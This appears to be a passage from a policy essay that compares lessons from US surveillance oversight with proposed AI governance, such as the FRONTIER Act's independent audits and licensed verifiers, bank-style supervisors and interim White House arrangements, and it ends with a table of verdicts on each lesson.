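Major surveillance reforms have tended to follow exposure. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate investigated, and in 1978 Congress passed the law that created the surveillance court. Congress ended bulk collection of telephone records two years after the Snowden leak. Secrecy kept voters from knowing about the abuses, and legislators gained little by looking for them.

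AI incidents become public much sooner than surveillance programmes do. The telephone records programme took seven years to leak, whereas OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in about ten days after the attack began. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers and asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. The day before, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

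OpenAI has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But attention has not yet led to a federal law. The House referred the bill to two committees after it was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

California and New York passed their AI safety laws in 2025, before any of these incidents. This suggests that reform doesn't always need a scandal, although both laws are less demanding than the proposals that followed the break-in.

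Waiting for a scandal is also much riskier with AI. Congress could stop the telephone records programme once the public learned of it, but no law could undo the deaths from an AI catastrophe. The amount of warning depends on how many near misses come first. Suppose, using invented figures, that visible near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes and that the two occur in random order. The chance that the first event is a catastrophe is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If Congress needs three near misses before it acts, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the third is 1 − (10/11)³, or about 25 per cent. The true ratio could be far better or worse, and some catastrophes may have no visible near misses.

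A disaster can also produce a bad law. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress amended Section 215 of the act in March 2006, and the government began using it for bulk collection two months later. Leicht fears that the next AI incident could provoke a similar overreaction, such as new export controls or sending in the NSA.

The lesson still applies, with a change. Congress will probably wait for something frightening before it legislates, so those who want a good law should write it beforehand and use near misses as opportunities to pass it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had evidently begun early, since its text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission.

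### How current proposals compare

The FRONTIER Act follows the first two lessons better than any existing American law. It would require large developers to have a yearly audit by a firm with experience hiring experts in frontier AI safety. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

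Besides checking compliance, the verifier would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards reduce a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. This is an improvement on surveillance oversight, where overseers seldom had to ask whether a programme was worthwhile, but capability evaluations cannot yet reliably quantify either the risks or the benefits. A verifier may also give the benefit of the doubt to a developer that chooses and pays it. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that had lost its independence, and Congress's audit agency would report on the problem each year.

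The bill is weaker on the other lessons. Trahan's summary lists no protection for whistleblowers, and nobody would have the job of arguing against a release. The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed, which would leave another overseer if the Commerce Department did its job badly.

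Wills' supervisors would have broader powers than the bill's verifiers. They could attend internal meetings, interview any employee, delay a release and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. Wills' proposal is the best suited to continuous checking and the one that makes expiring permissions possible.

But bank supervision also shows that supervisors can see a problem and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. An AI supervisor with so much discretion should have to publish its interpretations and explain in writing why it left a serious warning unresolved.

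Leicht doesn't expect a federal law soon enough, so he proposes that the White House tell developers to admit outside evaluators. After an incident, an official would call the developer's chief executive and ask for an investigation. He admits that this is an objectionable way to govern and would prefer legislation. This arrangement could put competent people inside the companies within weeks, but it would have no published rules, and the access could end whenever the White House lost interest. It is a poor substitute for a law, but a reasonable stopgap if Congress does nothing.

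The table gives the verdict on each lesson.

| Lesson | Is the cause present at AI developers? | Verdict | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on the overseen party's own account | Yes | Holds | Independent checks may be too slow for new models |
| Give overseers technical staff | Yes, and the pay gap makes it worse | Holds | The science of evaluation is too immature for experts to settle much |
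| Let someone argue the other side | Partly, but the missing side is the public exposed to the risk | Holds if changed | An advocate may see only the developer's version of the facts |
| Protect insiders | Yes, in a milder form | Holds if changed | AI staff already speak out |
| Publish aggregate statistics | Partly, but totals say little about catastrophic risk | Fails as a measure of safety | Counts of near misses work in aviation |
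| Publish interpretations of the rules | Yes, most clearly in the secret federal framework | Holds | Developers could stop just short of a published line |
| Make powers expire | No, because a safety law restrains the developer | Fails unless the developer needs permission to operate | Permanent rules may become outdated, and licences invite political abuse |
| Expect reform only after scandal | Partly, because AI incidents become visible sooner | Holds if changed | Two states passed laws before any scandal, and a first disaster may come too late |
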